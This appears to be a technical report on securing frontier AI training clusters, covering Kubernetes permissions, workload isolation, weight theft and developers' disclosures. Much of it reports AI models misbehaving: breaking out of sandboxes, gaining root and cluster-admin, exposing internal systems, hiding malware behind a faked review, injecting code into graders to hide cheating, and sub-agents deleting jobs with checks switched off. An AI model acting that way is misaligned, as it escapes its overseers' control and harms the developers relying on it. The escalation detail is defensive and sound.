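# Security controls in frontier AI training clusters: Kubernetes access, outbound traffic allowlists and verified builds

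## What a training cluster holds, who threatens it, and what developers have disclosed

A training cluster is the collection of networked machines, storage and scheduling software on which a company trains and tests an AI model. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the company's monitoring or safeguards. Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, must therefore keep the weights, the most valuable thing on the cluster, from leaving it, even though researchers need to run new and experimental code there every day.

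These companies publicly describe restricting who may command Kubernetes, the software that schedules work across the machines. They also describe issuing credentials that expire, blocking outbound network traffic except to approved destinations, and checking the software that enters the cluster. The earlier accounts deal mostly with theft by people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Both companies have since rebuilt parts of their defences.

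### From a command to a saved checkpoint

When a researcher at such a company wants to train a model, the program starts as source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change and who made it. The program uses outside packages for numerical work, reading data and driving the chips, many of them written by people no one at the company has met. An automated build system fetches the packages, runs tests and packs everything into a container image, a single file that holds the program and the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. The build system then uploads the image to a registry, an internal server for images. If a malicious package gets into the image during the build, it reaches every machine that runs the image.

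To start the job, the researcher's command-line tool sends a description of it to the Kubernetes API server, the normal way into the cluster. The description names the image, the number of accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic), the storage to attach and the identity under which the job will run. The API server first establishes who is making the request. It then checks the request against the rules of role-based access control (RBAC), which define what each identity may do to each resource. Finally, it applies admission policies, which can accept, change or reject a workload. For example, a policy might reject a job that asks for administrator rights over the machine it runs on. If the job passes these checks, the API server writes it to the cluster's database.

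A scheduler now looks for free capacity. Kubernetes schedules containers in groups of one or more, called pods, and runs them on machines called nodes. Once the scheduler has assigned a pod to a node, a small program on that node, the kubelet, downloads the image and starts the containers. Nobody has to log in to the node, which is convenient for researchers, but it also means that anyone the API server allows to create pods can run code of their choice on the nodes without a password for them.

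OpenAI has used Kubernetes for a decade. According to *OpenAI*, a case study by CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, the company started using it on Amazon's cloud in 2016 and moved to Microsoft's Azure in early 2017. Its engineers used Kubernetes mainly to queue and run batches of experiments. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters still built on Azure and Kubernetes. OpenAI has also advertised for people to scale Kubernetes on the machines that train its frontier models, in a job notice titled *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to "our computing clusters" but does not name the software that schedules them, so any claim about Kubernetes permissions at Anthropic is inference.

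A large training run uses thousands of accelerators. In the simplest arrangement, each one holds a copy of the model and works on its own slice of the data. After every step, they exchange gradients, the corrections each has computed, and average them so that the copies stay identical. A model too big for one accelerator must also be split, with each accelerator holding part of the weights. The exchange runs over a dedicated network, often with hardware that writes directly into another machine's memory and bypasses the operating system. Kubernetes network rules generally cover only the ordinary network path, so a pod they restrict there may still communicate freely over the dedicated network.

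The training job periodically writes a checkpoint to storage, a snapshot from which it can restart if a machine fails. A checkpoint is much larger than the model itself. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. Adam, a common optimiser (the routine that updates the parameters), keeps two running averages for each parameter, and the training program usually keeps a more precise copy of the parameter itself. At four bytes each, these three values add 12 terabytes. The job needs all 14 terabytes to resume, but a thief needs only the 2 terabytes of weights, or less if some loss of precision is acceptable.

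Training also leaves copies of the weights in accelerator memory during the run, in storage afterwards, and in the memory of every test job that loads a checkpoint to measure progress. OpenAI keeps its research weights in storage accounts connected to its research environment by private link, which reduces exposure to the public internet.

Supercomputing centres have dealt with a similar layout for longer. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, sets out a reference design for them and was published by the US standards agency NIST. The University of Memphis, in its written response, summarises the design as four zones: access, management, compute and data storage. The training job above passes through all four. NIST also recommends rebuilding nodes after each job where possible, so that nothing is left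 over for the next one. Memphis said it could not easily do this because of how people use its machines.

Supercomputing centres face the same kind of friction. *Assessing Risk in High Performance Computing Attacks* found that attacks on supercomputers began at the login nodes, where users connect, and spread from there to the rest of the organisation. The traditional defences for login nodes slowed computing down, and the paper concluded that centres were unlikely to deploy them. On a Kubernetes cluster, the closest equivalent to a login node is the researcher's laptop and its connection to the API server.

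### What there is to steal or spoil

OpenAI and Anthropic both prioritize protecting model weights, but for different reasons. OpenAI's 2024 post calls protecting unreleased weights paramount because they are core intellectual property. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) focuses on misuse. A thief who runs the model on outside machines avoids the company's classifiers and monitoring, and can hold the long series of exchanges that Anthropic thinks someone would need to get real help with a chemical or biological weapon. This difference affects which thieves each company plans for.

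Algorithmic secrets are the methods, settings and experimental results that let a developer train a better model for the same money. OpenAI lists them alongside the weights. They are much smaller than the weights, which makes them harder to protect in one respect. A training recipe fits in a text file or an employee's memory, so a cap on outbound bandwidth that would slow the theft of 2 terabytes of weights would not protect it.

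The cluster also holds credentials, the keys and tokens with which people and programs prove who they are. Most attackers want them for the access they give. A training job has to hold credentials to read its data and write its checkpoints, so an intruder who takes over the job can reach whatever the job could.

A training run has integrity if the model came from the code and data its developer intended. Someone with write access to the training data or the build could compromise that integrity by planting a behaviour in the model. Outbound traffic filters would not detect this, because no weights would need to leave the cluster. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses how the company's activities might contribute to a catastrophe, treats the poisoning of future models' training data by an existing model as one pathway to sabotage.

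### Ways in, and attackers who are already inside

Anthropic's May 2025 report describes six attack vectors. The first four are ways to gain access, the fifth is a way to extend that access, and the sixth is a way to remove stolen assets.

1. **Employee devices:** malware, phishing for credentials, or plain theft of a laptop or phone.
2. **Supply chain:** a compromised software library, a tampered development tool, or an attack on a cloud provider.
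3. **Physical attack:** breaking into an office to take devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coercing an employee.
4. **Cloud-hosted infrastructure and services:** internet-facing servers, the interfaces behind hosted models and internal tools, misconfigured cloud resources.
5. **Privilege escalation:** someone with legitimate but limited access extends it until it reaches the weights.
6. **Exfiltration:** unauthorised copying of data out of the environment, over the network, through a compromised device or by way of a third-party service.

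An outside thief would normally need to complete several steps in sequence, for example compromising a laptop through phishing, hijacking a session with the API server, gaining control of a pod that can read the storage, and finding a route out of the cluster. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* mentions an attempt at the first step, a spear-phishing campaign (forged messages to chosen individuals) against the company's own staff. An insider can skip the early steps, and some insiders need only the route out.

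A poisoned dependency can get into a cluster without a stolen account. It enters through the build and runs with the job's rights. The attacker can also be an AI model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of Anthropic's report by the security blog ai.rud.is, says the model submitted a code change to a real open-source project. The change hid a program for installing malware inside a legitimate bug fix, and the model used a second account to fake an approval for it. The project had nothing to do with a training cluster, but a cluster's build system has to withstand the same technique.

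The cloud provider's administrators control the physical machines, and often the layer that divides them into virtual ones, and Kubernetes permissions cannot restrict what they do at those levels. Anthropic's 2025 report requires third-party partners to run equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, audit logging and protections against their own insiders. The August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, warns that the attack surface grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies in maturity.

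A model that acts outside its task hardly needs the four ways in, because training and testing have already put it on a node, often with tools for running code. It starts at the fifth item on the list. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that, besides theft, it now had to contend with its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" and with people using models, Anthropic's or others', to attack its systems from outside.

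Harm can also occur without a breakout. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. By ai.rud.is's account, old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered this because the jobs were gone. It believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm that. A careless agent with valid credentials can do the same damage through the API server as a thief with stolen ones, which is a good reason to limit what any identity can do.

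### Which attackers the protections leave out

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a tier of protection in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. In the security half of ASL-3, the company promises to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" includes hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, whether through novel attack chains or by compromising an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build attacks on zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet.

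ASL-3 also covers employees, but a footnote limits which ones. Anthropic divides insiders into "basic" and "sophisticated" based on their access, regardless of skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has persistent access, or can request time-limited access, is a sophisticated insider, and ASL-3 does not cover the risk they pose. It therefore excludes ordinary researchers with a legitimate reason to access the weights, who are also the employees best placed to steal them. Anthropic does apply controls to these people, including requiring a second person to approve each grant of access, but it does not claim under ASL-3 that those controls are sufficient.

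Anthropic leaves out the strongest attackers because, it says, further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This argument is reasonable for chemical and biological weapons, since a government with its own laboratories has less to gain from the model than an amateur does. It looks weaker for a model that is good at breaking into computers, because a well-resourced government might want such a model very much. Anthropic wrote in its post of 31 August 2026 that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers.

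Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The August 2026 Risk Report still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains from its scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also said in the report that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher bar of defending against these attackers.

RAND, an American research institute, offers a scale on which to place such claims. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

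- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professionals who take opportunities as they find them.
- Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop the standard operations of the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, which mostly means the intelligence services of major states.
- Level 5 should stop the operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority.

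ASL-3's scope roughly matches RAND's level 3, except that it excludes insiders who can reach the weights, though Anthropic and RAND define their categories differently. The upper end of the scale may be out of reach for any company acting alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

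### The public record

Developers have disclosed this material across blog posts, risk reports, policy pages and job notices. OpenAI's 2024 post is the most direct description from either company of how the parts of a training cluster fit together. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six security measures to complement existing ones. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on the rules it was introducing for its research clusters. OpenAI has also issued an undated statement about its partnerships with foreign governments.

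Since 2025, Anthropic has made its disclosures mainly through risk reports, in which it argues how likely its models are to cause severe harm. The first was its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). Four more followed in 2026: a general report and a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in February, an alignment risk update in April, and a second general report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. All four have a section on the security of model weights. Anthropic also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, last revised in October. Among the cloud companies, Microsoft discusses building infrastructure for frontier models in *Accelerating open-source infrastructure development for frontier AI at scale* (2025).

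| Developer | Document | Date | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI | 3 May 2024 | Proposals |
| OpenAI | Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI | 5 June 2024 | Architecture overview |
| OpenAI | Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities | 18 August 2026 | Account of changes under way |
| OpenAI | OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security | Undated | General commitments |
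| Anthropic | Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections | May 2025 | Implementation report |
| Anthropic | 2025 pilot risk report | October 2025 | Risk report, redacted |
| Anthropic | Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Risk report |
| Anthropic | Risk Report: February 2026 | February 2026 | Risk report, redacted |
| Anthropic | Alignment Risk Update | 7 April 2026 | Risk report |
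| Anthropic | Risk Report: August 2026 | August 2026 | Risk report, redacted |
| Anthropic | Improving our alignment and security efforts | 31 August 2026 | Account of changes, made and under way |
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap | 19 October 2026 | Goals with dates, redacted |
| Microsoft | Accelerating open-source infrastructure development for frontier AI at scale | 13 October 2025 | Infrastructure post |

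The table omits Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which also train large models. Their absence is not evidence about how they secure their clusters.

### In place, under way, planned or redacted

The claims in these documents vary widely in strength, sometimes within a paragraph. The firmest describe completed changes. In its August post, for example, Anthropic says that its hardening work included setting its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Even that claim leaves open which clusters are covered and what exceptions apply. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that research sometimes makes exceptions vital, with other controls to compensate. In the same post, it introduces its list of protections for weights with "These measures may include", then describes each one in the present tense, as if it were already in use.

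Saying that a control is being implemented is different from saying that it is already required, and OpenAI made both claims in a post of August 2026. It wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, and directly below, that it "now" required stronger isolation for code that a model had written. That requirement alone doesn't show that every workload complied, but OpenAI also disclosed that a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next model, remained paused until engineers had moved them to the new environments. The pause is stronger evidence of enforcement than the requirement itself, because stopping non-compliant workloads delays the company's own work.

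Goals are weaker still. Some have a date, such as the 1 July 2027 date in Anthropic's roadmap for achieving "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Others have no date, only a statement that the developer "will" do something. OpenAI's statement for foreign governments contains several of these, including a promise to keep continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models. A single control can also be partly in place and partly a goal. In May 2025 Anthropic had preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth in place and expected that "over time" they would become low enough to make undetected theft of weights very difficult.

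Redaction is the hardest problem to allow for when reading these disclosures. The August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls on weight security, and ai.rud.is found that Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Any one control on the list therefore has a 60% chance of carrying a caveat the public cannot see. The February report contains an appendix whose title is redacted. OpenAI acknowledges that it withholds all details of its detection systems.

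Developers have fair reasons to withhold security details. A published list of gaps would help an attacker, and Anthropic's pilot report gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as the two reasons for its cuts. Anthropic showed the full report to its technical staff, an internal stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It asked the stress-testing team and METR whether the cuts were appropriate.

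Outside review has so far been of limited help in verifying these controls. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from the report's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part but did neither. METR expects different terms for future engagements, after Anthropic's announcement about deeper access for independent evaluators. A review on the earlier terms can find flaws in Anthropic's argument, but it cannot establish that a firewall rule exists on the cluster or that the rule blocks what Anthropic believes it blocks.

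## Kubernetes permissions and workload isolation

Anyone who can start a job on a Kubernetes cluster can run code on a machine that may hold model weights. Administrators therefore need to control who can reach the API server, what each caller can do through it, and what a running job can access. Developers confirm only in general terms that they do this. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its role-based access control (RBAC) policies follow least privilege, the principle that each identity gets only the permissions its work requires, and that its admission policies control container privileges and network access, but it did not publish the policies. How to write good policies is general engineering knowledge, much of it covered in the Kubernetes project's documentation.

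### Taking the API server off the public internet

The Kubernetes API server by default listens on port 6443 of the machine's first external network interface and encrypts each connection, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Encryption prevents eavesdropping, but anyone who can reach the port can still try to log in or exploit a flaw in the server. Tailscale's *Secure your AI training cluster* warns that an attacker who got in could copy model weights, use the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency or disrupt a training run that had been going for days. The warning is sound, though Tailscale has an interest in making it because it sells private networks.

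The usual remedy is to give the API server a private address and have researchers connect through a VPN or a proxy that checks their identity. OpenAI uses a VPN for its research environments. Tailscale offers a proxy that also checks the state of the device and lets researchers keep using kubectl, the standard command-line tool. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to its managed Kubernetes service, recommends private nodes, which by default exchange no traffic with the public internet. A cluster with private nodes can still have a public API server, so administrators using a managed cloud service need to check the nodes and the API server separately.

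Kubernetes places callers who have not proved their identity in the group `system:unauthenticated`. The Kubernetes guide *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises administrators to remove this group's permissions where possible, because they apply to anyone who can contact the API server over the network.

A private API server address does not stop code that is already on the cluster, since pods can normally reach the server from inside. Internal systems can also become public again. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, they attacked the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents (models running with tools) obtained cloud credentials on 19 July and used them to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet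 and pass it to internal machines. This potentially exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. OpenAI then added controls to prevent anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers. An auditor should therefore repeatedly scan for public endpoints from outside and check which identities could create new ones.

### How a request gets through

Every request to the API server has to pass authentication and authorisation. If it would change something, it also has to pass admission.

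The Kubernetes API server authenticates a request by trying its configured methods, such as client certificates and tokens, one after another until one succeeds and returns a username and sometimes a list of groups. If none succeeds, the server rejects the request. Kubernetes stores no user accounts of its own, so administrators cannot delete someone from the cluster when they leave. They have to close the account at the company's identity provider and also remove the permissions attached to the username. The Kubernetes project warns that otherwise anyone who manages to create an account with the same name inherits the old permissions.

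Each person, service and AI agent needs a separate identity. If a whole team uses one administrator account, the audit log cannot show who stopped a job. Google Cloud recommends giving every agent a dedicated service account, the Kubernetes identity for programs. An agent that uses its user's credentials can do whatever the user can, under the user's name. Administrators should also keep people out of the built-in `system:masters` group, whose members bypass all RBAC checks even after their roles are removed.

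Authorisation compares the requester's name, the action and the resource with the cluster's policies. RBAC rules only add permissions, so administrators cannot write a rule that forbids what another allows. A cluster can run several authorisation modules, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, a request may proceed if any one of them allows it. A permissive module left over from an old installation can therefore allow requests that the RBAC rules were written to exclude.

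At admission, by contrast, a single check can reject the request. Admission checks can also read the contents of the object, such as a job's settings, which authorisation modules cannot. But they apply only to requests that create, change, delete or connect to something, not to reads, so no admission policy can stop someone from reading a secret if RBAC allows it.

### Permissions that amount to more than they seem

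An RBAC permission pairs a verb, such as `get` or `create`, with a type of resource, such as pods. Most permissions apply within a namespace, a named partition of the cluster. Some permissions grant more access than they appear to.

Permission to create pods matters most, because nearly every researcher needs it in some form. A pod can mount any secret in its namespace and run as any service account there, so anyone who can create pods can, in effect, do everything those service accounts can do. The same is true of permission to create jobs, because jobs create pods. The Kubernetes project advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to put resources that need different levels of trust in different namespaces.

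The `nodes/proxy` permission gives access to the kubelet, the program that runs containers on each node. Someone with only the `get` verb on this permission can execute commands in every pod on the node, even though `get` appears to grant only read access. These commands bypass both admission control and the audit log. Monitoring tools sometimes request `nodes/proxy` to collect measurements, but the narrower `nodes/metrics` is usually enough.

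The table lists the permissions that the Kubernetes project singles out, with a reasonable holder for each.

| Permission | What it amounts to | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Create pods, jobs or other workloads | Use of every secret and service account in the namespace | Researchers, in namespaces that contain nothing beyond their own access |
| Get, list or watch secrets | Reading the contents, whichever of the three verbs it is | Individual services, for individual secrets |
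| `escalate` on roles | Writing a role with more rights than one has | Nobody, in routine work |
| `bind` on roles | Handing out roles one does not hold | The system that applies reviewed configuration |
| `impersonate` | Acting as another user | Administrators who otherwise work from a low-privilege account |
| Create service account tokens | Obtaining credentials for existing service accounts | The cluster's own components |
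| Create and approve client certificates | Issuing a login under any name, including a system component's | The cluster's own components |
| `nodes/proxy` | Running commands in any pod on a node | Nobody, if a narrower permission will do |
| Create persistent volumes | Access to the node's own files | Storage administrators |
| Patch namespaces | Loosening security and network rules by changing labels | Platform administrators |
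| Change admission webhooks | Reading, and sometimes altering, every object the cluster admits | Platform administrators |

Wildcards are risky because a role that covers "all resources" also covers resource types added to the cluster later. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* also advises against relying on the roles that Kubernetes creates by default. The default `edit` role, for example, allows users to read secrets.

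In the July 2026 incident, cluster permissions allowed one agent to escalate its access but limited another. At Hugging Face, an agent that controlled a compromised worker program used its ability to request tokens and its access to the kubelet to become root, the user with full privileges, on a production node. A different agent obtained a worker node's temporary credentials. It could read the entries for that node and its pod, but according to OpenAI's incident report, the cluster denied its attempts to list resources more broadly and to read secrets.

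### A role for one researcher

Suppose a researcher called Alice needs to submit jobs, read their logs and stop them, but must not be able to stop anyone else's. The last condition is harder than it looks, because RBAC has no concept of ownership. A rule that lets Alice delete jobs in a namespace covers every job there. The simplest solution is to give Alice a separate namespace and the following role:

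```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: job-submitter
  namespace: research-alice
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "watch", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The rules for pods and logs match an example in *Module 2.1* of KubeDojo's online course. An administrator attaches the role to Alice's username with a RoleBinding, which takes effect only in this namespace. Alice cannot open a shell in a running container, read secrets through the API, change a job after submitting it or access anything in a colleague's namespace. An administrator can check these limits with `kubectl auth can-i`, which shows whether an identity may perform a given action.

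The role also limits accidents such as the one ai.rud.is describes, in which jobs at Anthropic were deleted. An agent with Alice's credentials could delete only Alice's jobs.

Some teams will prefer one shared namespace, for instance because they use the same datasets and storage. They can enforce job ownership with admission policies instead. One policy labels each new job with the authenticated username, and another rejects any request from anyone else to change that label or delete the job. Administrators have to exempt the cluster's own clean-up processes, or finished jobs will pile up. Admission policies don't apply to read requests, so everyone with the role can still read everyone's logs. Logs often contain results and file paths, and sometimes credentials that a program has printed by mistake.

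In either arrangement, Alice's jobs can still use every secret and service account in the namespace, so it should hold only secrets she is already allowed to have and service accounts with few rights. A stricter option is to deny researchers permission to create jobs. They instead send requests to an internal submission service, which fills in a fixed template and creates the job. The template allows fewer dangerous settings, but the service becomes a powerful identity that administrators have to protect, and researchers with unusual experiments will keep asking for exceptions.

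### Keeping a permitted job from taking over its node

Alice's role does not limit what a job contains. Without further rules, a job could run a privileged container, which has nearly as much power over the node as the node's administrator.

Kubernetes has ready-made rules against this, the Pod Security Standards. The Baseline standard rejects privileged containers, containers that share the node's network or process list, and containers that mount the node's directories. The Restricted standard adds more conditions. Programs must not run as root or gain new privileges, and they must give up almost all Linux capabilities, the separate pieces into which Linux divides root's powers. The Kubernetes project recommends enforcing one of the two wherever administrators do not fully trust the people or programs that create pods. Administrators switch it on with a label on the namespace:

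```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: research-alice
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn: restricted
```

The second label warns Alice, the researcher, when she submits a job with forbidden settings. Enforcement applies to pods and not to the jobs that create them, so the API server accepts the job and then refuses its pods. Without the warning, she would see a job that never starts.

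During the July incident, agents used their access at Hugging Face to create a privileged pod in a connected cluster. The pod had access to the host's network, processes and filesystem. Kubernetes' Baseline policy forbids privileged pods and all three kinds of host access.

The standards leave several matters open, and administrators need policies of their own for them. For Alice's namespace, the policies should require that each job:

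- runs as one designated service account, without an API token in the container unless the program needs it;
- uses images only from the internal registry, with a signature check;
- runs only on the group of nodes assigned to the namespace;
- requests only the accelerators and storage that the team is entitled to;
- uses a sandboxed runtime if it will execute code that nobody has reviewed.

Administrators can write such policies in Kubernetes' built-in policy language or run them in an admission webhook, a separate program that the API server calls. A webhook can perform more complicated checks, but it can also go down. Administrators should decide in advance whether the API server will then admit jobs unchecked or refuse all new jobs until the webhook is back. Refusing is better for rules that protect nodes. Policies written in the built-in language avoid this problem.

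Anyone who can edit an admission policy can also disable it, so admission rules cannot reliably constrain an identity with cluster-admin, the role with full control of a Kubernetes cluster. At OpenAI, agents in a separate test run gained this role and then created a privileged pod with access to its host's files. Keeping the policies in a code repository and restoring them automatically helps. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its automated systems enforce the expected configuration on every change to its infrastructure, usually several times a day. If that configuration includes admission policies, the systems should soon reverse an unauthorised edit.

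### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Admission policies can block a job that requests privileged access to its node, but the job may still be able to gain that access by exploiting a flaw in the operating system. How hard this is depends on how much of the operating system the job shares with its host.

An ordinary container is a group of processes that Linux restricts to a limited set of files, processes and network connections. All the containers on a node share the same kernel, the core of the operating system. Whenever they open a file or send data, they make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The Linux kernel accepts several hundred kinds of system call, and a serious flaw in one can let code in a container take over the node.

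gVisor is an open-source container runtime that puts a second kernel in between. This kernel runs as an ordinary program. It answers most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. A virtual machine goes further and has a complete kernel of its own, while a hypervisor and the processor's virtualisation features keep it apart from the host. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped of most of its simulated devices, so that it starts faster and offers less code to attack. Kata Containers, another open-source project, runs Kubernetes pods inside lightweight virtual machines.

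| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Virtual machine or microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shares with the host | The whole kernel, including device drivers | A small part of the kernel's interface | The hypervisor, virtual devices and hardware |
| What an attacker has to break | The host kernel | gVisor, and then usually the host kernel too | The hypervisor or a virtual device |
| Cost in speed | Very little | Slower system calls and file access; little effect on pure computation | Slower start; some loss in storage and network access |
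| Other costs | None | Some programs do not run | Memory for each extra kernel; hardware virtualisation on the node |

How much gVisor slows a program depends heavily on how many system calls the program makes. A program that multiplies matrices for an hour makes few and hardly slows down, whereas one that installs packages and compiles code makes a great many. For agents that run generated code or unverified tools, Google Cloud recommends either Kata Containers or its own gVisor-based GKE Sandbox. Anthropic has written that its three main agent products each needed a different containment design, and that many of its most surprising security failures have come from containment.

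In 2024, OpenAI used gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks". In 2026, it ran training and evaluation tasks in Research CaaS (container-as-a-service), which gave each run an isolated container. On 9 July 2026, an agent taking a cybersecurity test gained root access to the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and a second agent did the same that night. Cloud nodes are often virtual machines, which protects neighbouring machines from a compromised node but does not separate containers on the same node.

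Agents got further on 19 July. They noticed that the node's Linux kernel had a recent, publicly known flaw and adapted an existing exploit for it. They used it to escape from a container of the internal package service, become root on the node and move through the connected environment. Escapes like this are the standard argument against relying on a shared kernel for isolation. gVisor would have helped only if the system calls it makes to the host kernel could not reach the vulnerable code.

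The next day, OpenAI required all Research CaaS workloads to run in microVMs. Its plan of action now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for all high-risk or untrusted model code. The plan also puts separate network restrictions on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. The second layer is necessary because a stronger sandbox would not have closed the agents' route to the internet, which led through a shared service they were meant to have access to.

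In its August post, OpenAI extended the requirement for stronger isolation to software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a program that grades a model's answers never runs the model's code on purpose, but it has to read text the model wrote. When OpenAI reviewed its models' behaviour, it found that they had sometimes tried to inject malicious code into the evaluator's container to hide their cheating.

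Moving everything to the new sandboxes took time. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards, which go beyond sandboxing, had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Anthropic has made a similar change but published fewer details. It wrote in August 2026 that it had moved the sandboxes for its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to "more robust isolation", and that it was asking unreleased models to try to escape from its virtualisation software. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In tests that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It found that models had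 used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. If that is typical, sandbox misconfigurations deserve at least as much attention as the choice between gVisor and a virtual machine.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses before an evaluation, and then try to escape. Humans should supervise the model closely and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The same test would suit a training cluster, because it would show whether the isolation holds against the model that will run there.

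### What training hardware changes

Training jobs need direct access to accelerators and fast networks, and the standard settings get in the way of both.

**Device drivers.** Accelerators need kernel drivers, which administrators on many clusters install and manage through privileged pods on every accelerator node. Baseline would reject these pods. Putting them in a separate namespace, where only the infrastructure team's reviewed deployment system can create anything, is safer than exempting the whole cluster. Another safer option is to build the driver into the node's disk image so that no privileged pod has to install it. Training jobs can then remain unprivileged and receive the accelerator through a device plugin, a component that makes specific devices available to a container.

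The GPU driver is still a weak point because it accepts complex commands from ordinary containers and runs in the host kernel, so its flaws are also kernel flaws. gVisor can support GPUs by passing some of those commands through, which leaves part of the host's driver exposed. A virtual machine can instead take over the whole GPU and run the driver in its own kernel. The processor must then block the GPU from accessing memory outside that virtual machine, and administrators must clear the GPU's own memory before the next user gets the GPU.

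Some training software performs better or is easier to set up with host networking, where a pod uses the node's network directly. Such a pod can often reach services that listen only for local connections, and on some clouds it can reach the metadata service, which supplies the node's credentials. Kubernetes network policies commonly do not apply to these pods. The better solution is to attach a separate network device to the pod, and modern network cards can appear as many virtual cards to allow this. Where host networking is unavoidable, the job should have the node to itself, and firewalls outside the node should filter its traffic.

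**Fast interconnects.** Kubernetes network rules generally do not apply to the dedicated network between accelerators, so the network itself has to filter that traffic. InfiniBand can be split into partitions whose members cannot communicate outside the partition, and Ethernet switches can enforce similar separation. The nodes must not be able to change these controls, since an attacker could gain root on one. A pod that uses this network also needs permission to lock memory in place, often through the Linux capability `IPC_LOCK`, which the Baseline standard does not allow. Administrators can permit that capability in trusted training namespaces and still enforce the rest of the standard.

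Keeping untrusted code off the training nodes reduces all three problems. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by attempting tasks, and many tasks require it to write and run programs. Those programs mostly need ordinary processors and no fast interconnect, so they can run in microVMs on separate, cheaper nodes that return only the results to the trainer. Virtualisation then slows down only the cheaper nodes. The trainer must still treat the results as untrusted input.

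Many of these arrangements assume that the node runs on a cloud provider's hypervisor. On bare metal, where the developer's software runs directly on the machine, an attacker with root may be able to alter the firmware, the low-level software in the hardware. Such changes can survive reinstalling the operating system. Anthropic added a platform security goal to its roadmap in October 2026 because its bare-metal deployments and its own data centres are growing. The goal is still a plan, with a target date of July 2027.

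Hardware memory encryption can protect weights from the infrastructure's operator or a compromised hypervisor. Google Cloud offers nodes that encrypt memory for both processors and accelerators. Google says this does not protect weights from an exploit in the application or from an authorised user with access to the node.

### Clusters that several teams share

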